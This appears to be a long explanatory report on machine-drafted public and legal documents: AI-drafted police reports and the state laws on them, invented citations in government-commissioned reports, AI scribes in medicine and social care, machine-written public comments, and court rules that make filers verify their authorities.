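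The worry about stray copies is reasonable, but a department can address it by storing the draft in its own system. The comparison to a word processor is weaker. When an officer deletes a sentence she typed herself, both versions came from her and a lawyer can ask her why she changed it, but she cannot explain why a model chose a phrase. The "headache" for prosecutors is a record that the defence might be entitled to see.

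Suppose, to use an example from EFF, a report states that a man "made a threatening gesture". Draft One cannot see gestures. If the phrase is missing from the first draft, the officer added it, presumably from memory, and the draft supports her. If the phrase is in the first draft, it came from something someone said or from the model. Without the first draft, an honest officer cannot prove that she added the phrase, and a dishonest officer can falsely attribute it to the model.

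Axon has since added usage reports that show administrators how many drafts each officer generates and how many reports each officer submits or copies. The May 2026 user guide also lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report" among its auditing tools, so the company has evidently built some way to keep first drafts. It did so after a California law made keeping them compulsory.

### Refusals and new laws

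Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refused to accept any police narrative written with AI assistance, though their memo left open accepting them once the products improve. The district attorney in Santa Clara County, California, asked police to disclose their use of Axon's Draft One. One department there started using the tool before Axon had finished the disclosure feature. In September 2026, as more Michigan departments adopted such tools, the Wayne County prosecutor urged caution, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026).

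A prosecutor's refusal to accept AI-drafted police reports takes effect immediately and needs no legislation. But it applies in only one county, and it depends on officers admitting that they used AI, since even experienced supervisors cannot tell whether a report was drafted with it.

The Utah Legislature passed the first state law on the subject, *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as SB 180. California followed with SB 524, now *Penal Code section 13663*. The state's public defenders sponsored it, and police chiefs and officers' associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

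| | Utah, from May 2025 | California, from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A disclaimer that the record contains AI-generated content | The name of each AI program, and the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence" |
| Signature | The author certifies having read and reviewed the record for accuracy | The officer verifies having reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct |
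| First draft | No duty to keep it | The agency keeps it as long as the official report |
| Audit trail | None | The agency records who used AI and what footage went into the report |
| Vendor's use of police data | Not covered | No selling or sharing, except for the agency's purposes or under a court order |

California's signature requirement is stricter than Utah's. An officer in California vouches for the facts in the report, while one in Utah certifies that she reviewed it for accuracy, which can be true even if she missed an error. But Utah's law covers more reports, because it applies to any police record made with generative AI. California's covers programs that draft automatically from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it may not apply when an officer types her notes into an ordinary chatbot.

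California's duty to keep the draft also has gaps. It applies only to the first draft, and Draft One lets an officer add details or ask for a longer or shorter version. Agencies need not keep her notes or the company's instructions to the model. Under the law, a draft is not the officer's statement, so a lawyer probably cannot treat a sentence in it as something she said. That is fair to the officer, who did not write it, and the lawyer can still use the draft to show what she changed. The section sets no penalty for agencies that ignore it.

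The Utah Legislature's SB 205, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have required agencies to publish which safeguards they used, such as minimum edits and planted errors, and whether officers could turn them off. The state Senate passed it 28 to 0 in February 2026, but it died in March.

### What a defence lawyer could ask

In most cases the officer testifies, and the lawyer has to find out how much of her report is her own account. Whether a court will admit an AI's output as evidence is a separate question. Each question below can be answered only if someone has kept the relevant record from the day of the arrest.

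| Question for the officer | Record needed | Does California's law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentences did you write? | The first draft and the signed report | Yes |
| Did you see this, or did you read it in the draft? | The footage, the first draft and any notes made beforehand | The first draft, and a record of which footage was used |
| What did you tell the program before it wrote the draft? | Her typed and dictated details | No |
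| Did you ask for more than one version? | Every draft, with times | Only the first draft |
| How long did you spend checking it? | The times of the draft and the signature | No, though Axon's logs show both events |
| Did you have to find planted errors or make a minimum number of edits? | The department's settings on that date | No |
| What was the program told to write? | Axon's instructions and the version of the model | No |

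Neither the officer nor her department can answer the last question. Adams points out that the report comes from the transcript, the vendor's instructions and the underlying model, and that the vendor keeps its instructions secret as intellectual property. He doubts that this secrecy is justified for a document that can lead to someone's imprisonment. A judge could let the defence lawyer read the instructions under an order not to share them, as courts already do with other trade secrets.

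The defense lawyer needs these records before the client decides whether to plead guilty, because there is usually no cross-examination after a guilty plea. The first draft and the signed report are both short, so a public defender with ten minutes for a case could compare them. She might find that the officer changed only the planted errors and the date. That would be a good reason to watch the video, though it would not prove the report false.

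A log can't show whether an officer remembers an event or only the draft she read. The best evidence would be a few saved sentences that she wrote or dictated on her own before opening the program.

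## What happens when public offices write and receive machine-made text?

A defence lawyer has a reason to doubt a police report and may have footage to compare it with, but few other official documents have such sceptical readers. A ministry publishes the report it has paid for, a doctor trusts the last note in a patient's file, and a council officer answers a letter without knowing whether its sender wrote it. Language models now write some of the text in each of these kinds of document.

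### Invented books in an Australian review

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, under which jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations can lose their benefits. The contract was worth about A$440,000 (CFO Dive). The department published the final report on its website in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at Sydney University, found false references in it and alerted the press (Fortune, 2025).

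The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released its correspondence with Deloitte. On August 22 a journalist sent the department a list of suspect sources. Two were books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that neither existed, though she had published blog posts with similar titles. Deloitte had cited one of the books on five pages. A 2012 journal article also seemed not to exist. An article by Terry Carney was real, but Deloitte had given it the wrong title and cited it to support a principle of software design. According to the journalist, Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on benefits.

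Deloitte's staff apologised and blamed the errors on poorly transcribed citations. On September 2 the firm told the Finance department that it had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. It said it had already told the employment department the cause. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary in the employment department, replied that it had not. Her department had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code, but nobody had told it that AI was used for the footnotes.

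Rishniw demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22 percent of the contract price, and Deloitte did. In its October 14 apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that its people had not followed the proper review and oversight processes.

Deloitte had sent a corrected version in late September and maintained that its findings still held. That is plausible for the analysis of the code, which did not depend on any book. It is harder to accept for the legal part, because the first version contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment and Deloitte had to revise its summary of *Amato*, a case about welfare debts. Since Deloitte kept its findings after some of the report's sources turned out not to exist, readers can reasonably question what supported them.

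The false references came from a task that seemed too minor to check, as they did for the expert in *Kohls v. Ellison* who left "[cite]" in his notes. Because the invented books resembled Crawford's real work, readers could tell they were fake only if they knew her work or looked the books up.

### A film from a style guide

The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Education Accord NL Available to the Public* (2025) announced a ten-year plan for the Canadian province's schools, with 110 proposals. About two weeks later, Price (2025), in *Canada*, quoted the broadcaster CBC's finding that the plan had at least 15 citations to works that do not exist. One cited a 2008 National Film Board film called *Schoolyard Games*. The University of Victoria's style guide uses that title in a fake example of citation format, according to Plagiarism Today's *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources*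 (2025). The example was probably in a model's training text.

The education minister, Bernard Davis, replied that 15 of 450 sources was about 3 percent and did not affect the plan's credibility. But his figure includes only the fakes that people had found by then. It also treats every source as equally important, although one study may support an expensive proposal. For example, Deloitte's ten-year plan for hiring health workers in the same province cited an article on whether it pays to recruit inside the province instead of overseas. CTV News reports that the article was never published.

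The school plan cost more than C$755,000, according to The Independent's *PCs ‘not prioritizing’ review of AI policies following Education Accord scandal*. In the same article, a spokesperson for the new premier said that reviewing AI policy was not a priority. In The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government*, the education department called the AI-generated references unacceptable and promised strict review of any use of AI in government.

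### The football match that never took place

In Britain, safety advisory groups advise local councils on the safety of events such as football matches. On October 16, 2025, the group in Birmingham advised Aston Villa to sell no tickets to visiting fans of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli club, for a match on November 6. After heavy public criticism, the group met again on October 24, and West Midlands Police gave it a written report on the risks. According to the report, Maccabi's last match in the UK had been against West Ham on November 9, 2023, but no such match took place.

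Cooke (2026) reports in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told police inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report. Another interviewee told them that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford had told MPs on December 1 that the source was social media, and on January 6 that it was a Google search. He corrected himself by letter six days later. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concludes that he had not meant to mislead MPs, because officers had used Copilot without authorisation and had not at first told him.

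The invented match was the easiest error to expose, but it cannot have caused the original decision, which was made eight days before the written report. Cooke listed seven other inaccuracies in the report and did not attribute them to AI. For example, the force wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river in Amsterdam in 2024, but Dutch police said that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown there by a pro-Palestinian group. The force also wrote that 5,000 officers had been on duty. The Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200 and recalled mentioning 5,000 for a different match, in Paris.

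The Home Affairs Committee later saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam had also started with a Copilot query. A commander included some of this material in a letter to the advisory group on October 10, before the decision. AI may have mattered more than Cooke's letter suggests, though the published evidence does not show how much. Both inquiries blamed confirmation bias, as officers already expected trouble from these fans and did not test what seemed to confirm it. A tool that produces plausible support on request makes this bias worse.

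Better records might have settled what the Dutch police said. Nobody recorded the video call, and the British officer who took handwritten notes threw them away after writing them up in an e-mail. Part of the written report also bypassed the force's intelligence staff, who would normally have validated it. One officer told inspectors that the force based its main media messages on the same report.

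### Regulations in twenty minutes

The U.S. Department of Transportation plans to have a language model draft regulations. ProPublica obtained notes of a meeting at which Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, set a goal of getting from the first idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He expected Google's Gemini to take no more than 20 minutes of that time. "We want good enough," he said. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that it had not yet published.

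At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 department employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. His sample looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the actual text of the regulation. The presenter was not very worried about hallucinations because he expected staff to catch them. One employee concluded that their job would be to proofread. The department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people are left to check the drafts.

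The presenter also called most of the text in these documents' preambles "word salad". Some of it is repetitive, and a model could reasonably draft those parts. But an American agency also uses the preamble to explain why it chose a rule and how it answered the public's objections, and courts can strike down the rule if that reasoning is inadequate. Asking Gemini to write the explanation after the agency has chosen the rule carries the same risk as asking a model to write a judge's reasons.

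Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law, told ProPublica that agencies should try these tools, but with a lot of scepticism. The Treasury has reported a tool that picks out regulations to repeal and drafts the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

### Decisions about one person

In early 2026 Canada's immigration department, IRCC, refused permanent residence to a health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. The refusal described her work as wiring control circuits and building robot panels. Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties* quotes the Toronto Star's report that the letter came with a disclaimer. The disclaimer stated that the department had used generative AI to support processing, that an officer had verified all generated content,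 and that AI had not made or recommended the decision.

IRCC's briefing note *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* rules out using generative AI tools to support decisions on applications. IRCC repeated that position to journalists for New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. Perhaps staff saw summarising a file as processing rather than deciding, but a wrong summary of an applicant's job can decide the outcome of an application that depends on that job.

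Nobody outside the department knows whether a model invented the duties or somebody mixed up two files. Either way, an officer who compared the description with the application would have seen the mismatch, so the verification claimed in the disclaimer either did not happen or failed. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports that the department reopened the file after the applicant's lawyer asked for reconsideration. The applicant was lucky that the error was absurd, because she might have mistaken a description of a slightly more junior laboratory job for the officer's own judgment.

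Britain's Home Office has tested a model that summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. According to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers with a summary reviewed the transcript 23 minutes faster than colleagues without one, a saving of 32 percent, and their decisions were of similar quality. But specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the finding on decision quality applies only to checked summaries. The 23 minutes do not appear to include the specialists' time.

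The summaries also gave no references to the transcript, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search for its source. Omissions are even harder to notice. If an applicant mentions a beating once, on page 38, and the summary leaves it out, the caseworker will learn of it only by reading that page, though the tool was meant to reduce such reading.

In April 2026 Home Office minister Norris told Parliament in *Asylum* (2026) that the department had not yet rolled out the summaries operationally, although he also listed the tool among those in use. Later that month he added that caseworkers cannot use it to decide a claim. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, Alsherif and Deen (2026) counter that the Home Office is using the tool and that this could be unlawful. They identify the model as GPT-4o, which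 dates from 2024, so a newer model would probably make fewer errors.

### From a conversation to the file

Doctors increasingly use "AI scribes" to turn consultations into written notes. As with police reports, software transcribes a recording and a language model drafts the note from the transcript, picking out what matters. The doctor edits and signs the draft, which then joins the patient's permanent record. *For the record* explains that transcription only has to be faithful to what people said, but deciding what the record can safely leave out takes judgment.

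Mistakes arise in both transcription and drafting. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a clinic where the software transcribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". Another draft included advice to continue chemotherapy, which is outside a cardiologist's role, because the patient had mentioned having cancer. The clinic's doctors caught these errors and still liked the tool, which cut their documentation time by about 30 percent and let them look at the patient instead of the keyboard.

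Ontario gave little weight to accuracy in its large-scale purchase of AI scribes, which write notes of medical consultations. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the province's purchasing agency gave bidders the same two simulated consultations. Of the 20 vendors it approved, 9 submitted notes with fabricated content, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the notes. Accuracy counted for 4 percent of a bidder's score and a presence in Ontario for 30 percent, and a bidder could win approval with a zero for accuracy.

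These are counts of vendors that made at least one such error in two attempts, so the error rate for a single note is probably lower. But the evaluators did not watch vendors produce the notes, so vendors could have picked the best of several tries. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) notes that the results apply only to tools available up to the summer of 2025. The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, told reporters that doctors make the final decisions (CP24, 2026), but the software did not require doctors to confirm that they had checked a note.

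A trial in a Californian health system gives a better idea of how often notes go wrong in practice. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 doctors who volunteered to use a scribe for two months in 2024. The doctors rated 356 of the 7,545 drafts, usually later the same day:

- 18 percent left out something the doctor would have included;
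- 11.5 percent contained something nobody had said;
- 9.3 percent included or misattributed something from the conversation by mistake, such as a spouse's anxiety medicine listed as the patient's;
- 5.3 percent had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

The doctors judged the drafts from memory, without checking them against a transcript, so they probably missed some omissions. They also edited lightly, leaving 15 percent of a sample of 960 drafts unchanged. One doctor changed an average of 1.9 percent of the words and another 69 percent, a gap that is hard to explain by draft quality alone.

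Smaller studies also find that omissions outnumber inventions. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists one study that found 1 invented statement and 6 omissions in 50 notes, and a 2026 study that found 2 hallucinations and 25 omissions in 100 Gemini 2.5 Pro summaries. Stronger models seem to make up less but leave out nearly as much. Omissions are harder for the doctor to catch because no sentence on the page looks wrong.

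### Why a small error lasts

If doctors corrected nine out of ten of the serious errors that Taylor and colleagues counted, about one note in 190 would still enter the record with such an error. A patient with 20 visits would then have roughly a 10 percent chance of having at least one such error in their file.

By the time the error matters, it is usually hard to correct. The doctor has seen hundreds of other patients, and if the clinic has deleted the recording, the note is the only evidence of what anyone said. A new doctor who reads that the patient has diabetes will treat this as fact rather than as one colleague's unchecked draft. Archivists such as Duranti would say that this is how a record is meant to work, as a stand-in for the fact.

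Software can then write new text from what is in the file. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes a test with simulated patient records in which an AI summary stated that a doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug because the patient's condition was getting worse. According to the record, the doctor raised it because the patient had tolerated the starting dose well. Both versions mention the same drug and the same increase, so a quick check would not expose the mistake, and the next doctor would believe that the disease was advancing.

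Social workers face the same problem with less to check the text against, because no blood test can confirm a family's account of a bad week. In Britain, 85 local authorities use AI transcription in social care, according to CARE (2026), which also mentions official records with false warnings that someone was suicidal. The figure of 85 comes from a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, which interviewed 39 social workers from 17 authorities (Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*). Interviews can show that such errors happen but not how often.

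Many of the social workers were enthusiastic. Parker (2026) writes in *Scribe and Prejudice*, for the Probation Institute, that the tools could give them considerably more time with the people in their care. Parker also quotes the study's finding that social workers take full responsibility for the output but disagree widely about how reliable it is. BASW's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* warns that they may also face professional or legal consequences for a wrong note. Social workers therefore carry the risk of errors, despite having the least time to check for them, while their employers get most of the saving.

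AI meeting notes can also reach the wrong people. In September 2024, an unapproved transcription tool that a former staff member had used recorded a meeting about patients at an Ontario hospital, then automatically sent its notes to current and former staff. The Auditor General of Ontario found that the province's civil servants also used unapproved tools, with 94 percent of their use of popular generative AI websites between April and August 2025 on sites other than the approved one.

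### Clerks made mistakes too

Defenders of these tools reply that human records were never accurate, and the few direct comparisons mostly support them. In the test with simulated patient records, raters found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians', but the AI's summary got the higher overall rating in only 25 of 70 cases. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports a hospital trial with scores for 18 pairs of notes on the same appointments. The AI's notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6. The AI did better on thoroughness and organisation and slightly worse on accuracy (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5), but 18 pairs are too few to conclude much from the accuracy gap. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* reports that intensive care staff already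 leave a great deal out of their notes.

A patient therefore has no strong reason to prefer a hurried doctor's typing to a scribe's draft that the doctor has read. The comparison is different if nobody reads the draft. A doctor who forgets to write something down may still remember it at the next appointment, and she can explain a strange phrase she wrote if a colleague asks. If she signed a machine's note without reading it, nobody can explain why the phrase is there.

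An AI scribe that confuses two drug names can do so on the same day in every clinic that bought it, whereas a human clerk's mistakes are mostly his own and end when he leaves. The shared error could be easier to find and fix centrally, but only if someone compares the notes from different clinics.

The reply that people make mistakes too is weaker for references. People have always copied page numbers and titles wrongly, and many of West Midlands Police's errors look like ordinary exaggeration and muddle. But civil servants, even tired ones, do not usually make up two books and attribute them to a living scholar. An invented source therefore suggests more strongly than a typing error does that nobody consulted the literature at all.

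### Letters that cost almost nothing to write

A letter to a public office, like a legal brief, used to be some evidence of effort. If a council received forty differently worded objections to a housing scheme, it could assume that about forty residents had each spent an hour or so writing. Relying on this evidence favoured people with spare time and a good education, but it helped overworked offices decide what to take seriously.

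Campaigners were faking public comments on government plans before ChatGPT. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 plan to repeal American internet rules were fake, and that a single college student had submitted 7.7 million of them. Much of the text was repetitive, which helped analysts to spot it. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019) showed that a language model can avoid this repetition. Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, used one to write 1,001 different comments on a plan for Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them. They made up more than half of the comments the government received, and people who tried to tell them from real ones did no better than guessing. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew them.

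Politicians' offices cannot easily tell machine-written e-mails from human ones either. For *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), Kreps and Kriner sent about 32,000 e-mails to more than 7,000 American state legislators. The reply rate for e-mails written by GPT-3 was less than two percentage points lower than for those written by people.

It is harder to establish how much real correspondence now comes from language models. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated from word patterns in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* that about 18 percent of the text of complaints to the U.S. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was AI-assisted by late 2024. The bureau received about 3.2 million complaints that year, up from 1.7 million in 2023. Most of them concerned credit reports, and credit-repair companies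 file such complaints in bulk, so AI is not the obvious cause of the increase. The federal courts, where the number of cases people bring without a lawyer has nearly doubled, are the better-documented example.

People who find it hard to write to officials benefit considerably. Liang and colleagues found slightly more AI-assisted complaints in areas where fewer people have degrees. Shin, Kim and Shin studied the same bureau's files in *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (2023) and found that complaints probably written with AI more often won some relief from the company. This could be because more capable people used AI, but in their experiments readers were also more willing to compensate someone after ChatGPT had improved the wording of a complaint. People with good cases and poor English have presumably been losing money for years because of how their complaints read.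 By the same reasoning, polished complaints with weak cases may now succeed when they should not.

When people use chatbots to write to public offices, the extra work falls on whoever has to answer. Under Britain's Freedom of Information Act, a council normally has 20 working days to respond to a request, and it can refuse on grounds of cost only if the work would take more than about 18 hours. A resident with a chatbot can write one such request a minute. Even if each request is reasonable, one person can use up time that the council would otherwise have spent on other people's requests.

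In principle, public consultations weigh arguments rather than count supporters, so a thousand machine-written objections that make the same argument should count as one. American agencies have to respond to the significant points that commenters raise, however many people raise them. Someone still has to find those points, and agencies are developing AI tools to sort and categorise the comments. These tools could help staff read more carefully by grouping near-identical letters. They could also put a comment from an engineer who has spotted a real flaw into the same group because it opens with the same complaint, and then nobody would read the part that describes the flaw.

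## Which rules would make machine-drafted documents traceable and someone answerable?

Public offices cannot read everything people now send them, and some cannot read everything their own software writes. Judges and legislators have mostly responded with rules about who must vouch for a text and what records that person must keep. None of the available rules addresses all four problems: false content, unread text, text whose origin is lost, and too much text.

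| Rule | False content | Unread text | Lost origin | Too much text | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use | No | No | Partly | No | Honest users attract suspicion |
| Signer verifies authorities | Yes, if the signer does it | Partly | No | Slightly | Time for every citation |
| Attach the cited passage | Yes, for authorities | Partly | No | Slightly | Hard for people without a legal database |
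| Keep prompts and drafts | Only once a dispute starts | Only once a dispute starts | Yes | No | Privacy and privilege |
| Watermark AI text | No | No | Until someone rewrites it | No | Every toolmaker has to take part |
| Run style detectors | No | No | Weakly | No | False accusations |
| Sign files cryptographically | No | No | Partly | No | Managing keys |
| Make toolmakers liable | Partly | No | No | No | Dearer or more timid tools |

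### Disclosing the tool

Some judges require lawyers to state whether they used AI, usually through a standing order, which sets rules for all the cases before one judge. *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2025), from a federal judge in Colorado, is a demanding example. It requires every filing to carry a certificate stating whether AI was used, signed by everyone who contributed to the drafting. If they used AI, they must certify that a person checked any language it drafted, even if someone edited that language later, and that the cited authorities are real. Wang may strike a filing without a certificate, but the party can file it again.

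According to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*, lawyers in the federal Northern District of Texas must disclose AI use on the first page of a brief, while those in the neighbouring Eastern District must verify what the AI produced.

A disclosure label shows that a document was drafted with AI, but not whether it contains errors. A brief that a lawyer drafted with Claude and checked line by line carries the label, while a brief that an associate wrote by hand and got wrong does not. A judge who reads the labelled brief more sceptically penalises the lawyer for being honest. The labels will also become less informative as AI becomes part of ordinary software, because nearly every brief will carry one.

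Wang's requirement that every contributor sign has an advantage, though. In *Lacey*, Copeland passed AI-generated research to another firm without mentioning where it came from, and nobody there asked. If he had needed to sign a certificate, the question would have come up before the lawyers filed.

Disclosure is most useful when readers cannot check the text themselves, as with a witness statement that a model may have rephrased. Australia's employment department would have known to check Deloitte's footnotes if the firm had disclosed that AI was formatting them. But the Canadian immigration refusal described the wrong job despite carrying a disclaimer.

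### Making the signer vouch for the text

Several courts have stopped asking about the tool, or ask about it only as a reason for checking, and make the signer answer for the authorities. Their rules have reached different stages:

| Court or body | What the signer vouches for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Florida Supreme Court | She has read the filing, and its authorities "exist and are accurately cited" | In force since June 15, 2026 |
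| Texas Supreme Court | She has verified the filing's accuracy, and its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Proposed in June 2026 for October 1; no final order by September 22 |
| State Bar of California | She has checked that no authority is fabricated, misstated or out of context | Proposed; second comment period closed August 6, 2026 |
| Tenth Circuit | A person has checked all authorities and quotations | Adopted November 2026; sanctions from January 2027 |
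| Fifth Circuit | Nothing beyond the general rules | Declined to adopt a special rule in 2024 |

With *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), the Supreme Court of Florida amended Rule 2.515, which governs signatures, and barred the state's lower courts from requiring any AI disclosure. Several judicial circuits had issued their own disclosure and certification orders, which the court called reasonable but a patchwork. The amended rule covers both lawyers and self-represented litigants. Signers vouch to the best of their knowledge that there are good grounds for the filing, but the line about authorities lacks that qualification. Under that wording, a lawyer who cites an invented case breaks the rule even if she sincerely believes the case is real. Florida also expressly requires the signer to have read the document, as federal Rule 11 did until 1993.

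The Supreme Court of Texas's *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) lists quotations and holdings, where errors are harder to catch, so "accurately cited" cannot mean only that the name matches the reference. Under an official comment, verification matters whether or not the signer used AI, and the rule does not govern disputes over how to interpret a real case. A judge must also try lesser sanctions before dismissing a case, or explain why they would not work. That protects a tenant who trusted a chatbot from losing her case over one bad citation. The court's list of orders released by September 22 did not include a final version, and Demir still described the rule as a proposal in October.

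The first draft of California's proposed rule would have required lawyers to verify every AI output, according to LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). Read literally, that would include even a list of ideas that a lawyer glanced at and discarded. The revised text, in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls for professional judgment about inputs and outputs but keeps a firm duty to verify authorities. That duty covers authorities cited to clients, who have no judge to protect them from a bad citation. Managing lawyers would have to make reasonable efforts to set AI policies for their firms. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved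 on October 31, also address verification.

The Tenth Circuit, based in Denver, is the first federal appeals court to adopt a special rule on AI hallucinations. Its clerk, Chris Wolpert, acknowledged that lawyers already had to check their filings but said the court kept receiving unchecked ones, as InternetUA reports from Reuters. The judges may fine a filer who breaks the rule, make her pay some of the other side's fees, treat the affected issue as waived, or dismiss the appeal, according to Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. Waiver is also among the penalties in the Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Order Adopting New Procedural Rule*. In a criminal appeal, a prisoner can lose a good argument through waiver because his lawyer did not check a citation, so a fine on the lawyer would be fairer.

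Connecticut's judges have adopted a verification rule that covers more kinds of material than most. Lawyers and self-represented filers there must verify any evidence that generative AI produces, as well as citations, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

### Were the old rules enough?

The Fifth Circuit considered and rejected a rule that would have made filers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked the text. Thirteen judges, professors and lawyers sent comments, and many thought existing rules already covered the problem. An article in the Texas Lawbook called the draft "largely redundant" and warned that it might invite satellite litigation, meaning side disputes about the certificate. The court instead posted a notice, *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, reminding lawyers that "I used AI" would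 not excuse an offence.

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), the court's chief judge called the problem one "that is getting worse—not better", but she sanctioned the lawyer, Heather Hersh, without any special rule. Hersh had signed a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, and the judges concluded that she had taken no steps to verify it. They already had the power to punish her, so the objection that a special rule would be redundant is right as far as punishment goes.

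The better argument for Florida's approach is that it tells people what the duty is. The federal standard, "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", means little to a first-time filer, but she can check whether "the authorities exist". It is not yet known whether clearer wording reduces false citations, because Florida's rule is less than six months old and nobody has published a comparison with states that kept their old wording.

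A certificate will do little if nobody checks it, but courts could check a random sample. Suppose a court receives 1,000 briefs a month with 20 citations each, and a clerk looks up every citation in a random 5 percent of the briefs. At ten minutes per citation, the 50 briefs would take about 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. A lawyer who files 20 briefs a year would have a 64 percent chance of at least one audit. Random audits would make false citations more likely to be caught, but no court seems to have adopted them.

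### Attaching the source

A court could also require filers to attach or link the passage they rely on. Some courts already require something similar for narrower reasons. Lawyers in New York's federal trial courts must give copies of cited cases to opponents without lawyers if the cases are available only in commercial databases. In England's Court of Appeal, the parties supply a bundle of authorities, normally no more than ten, with the relevant passages marked.

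If filers must attach each cited case with the relevant paragraph highlighted, they do the searching instead of the reader. A clerk who needs ten minutes to find and open a case may need one minute to compare the highlighted paragraph with the sentence in the brief, so checking 20 citations would take 20 minutes instead of more than three hours. A filer would have to forge a nonexistent case to attach it, and she will usually notice a false quotation while looking for the paragraph. She may still miss a misstated holding, but a reader with the passage beside the claim is much more likely to notice it.

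Two earlier cases show what such a rule should avoid. In *Mata*, the lawyers responded to the judge's order to produce their cases by attaching text that ChatGPT had invented. A link to a public database would be harder to fake than a copy. In Ohio, Arleesha Wilson answered a similar order with a mass of irrelevant case law, so the rule should require the supporting passage rather than a collection of decisions.

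Requiring filers to attach a copy of each case they cite is hardest on people without access to a commercial database. A litigant who found a case quoted in somebody else's brief may be unable to get a copy. Courts could let her mark the citation "could not obtain" and have a clerk look it up, which would still be less work than checking every citation. The attachment requirement would also slow down anyone who uses a model to produce dozens of long briefs, since each citation would again take a person a few minutes.

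### Keeping prompts, drafts and logs

In *Fletcher*, Hersh first told the judges that her quotations came from "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges read the summaries of each case on several free legal websites and could not find the quotations. A saved chat log would have settled the matter quickly, and would have protected her if she had been telling the truth.

California's SB 524 already requires police to keep the first draft of a report made with AI. No statute requires companies to keep similar records, but federal prosecutors now have reason to look for them. Robinson (2026) reports in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memorandum on December 3, 2026 about how prosecutors should judge a company's compliance programme. Prosecutors are to consider whether the company's records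 permit a reliable account of what people told an AI system, what warnings they received and what the system did. Robinson's example is an agent that reprices a supply contract overnight, e-mails the other company and books the order while no employee is at work.

The memorandum says prosecutors should examine whether zero data retention is reasonable, though it creates no new legal duty and prescribes no method of record-keeping. Under zero data retention, the AI company does not store prompts and outputs. Many firms choose this arrangement to protect confidential information. Under the State Bar of California's proposal, a lawyer deciding whether a tool is safe for client secrets should consider whether it retains data. To protect its clients, a law firm could therefore choose a tool that keeps nothing and later have to explain to a prosecutor why no record exists.

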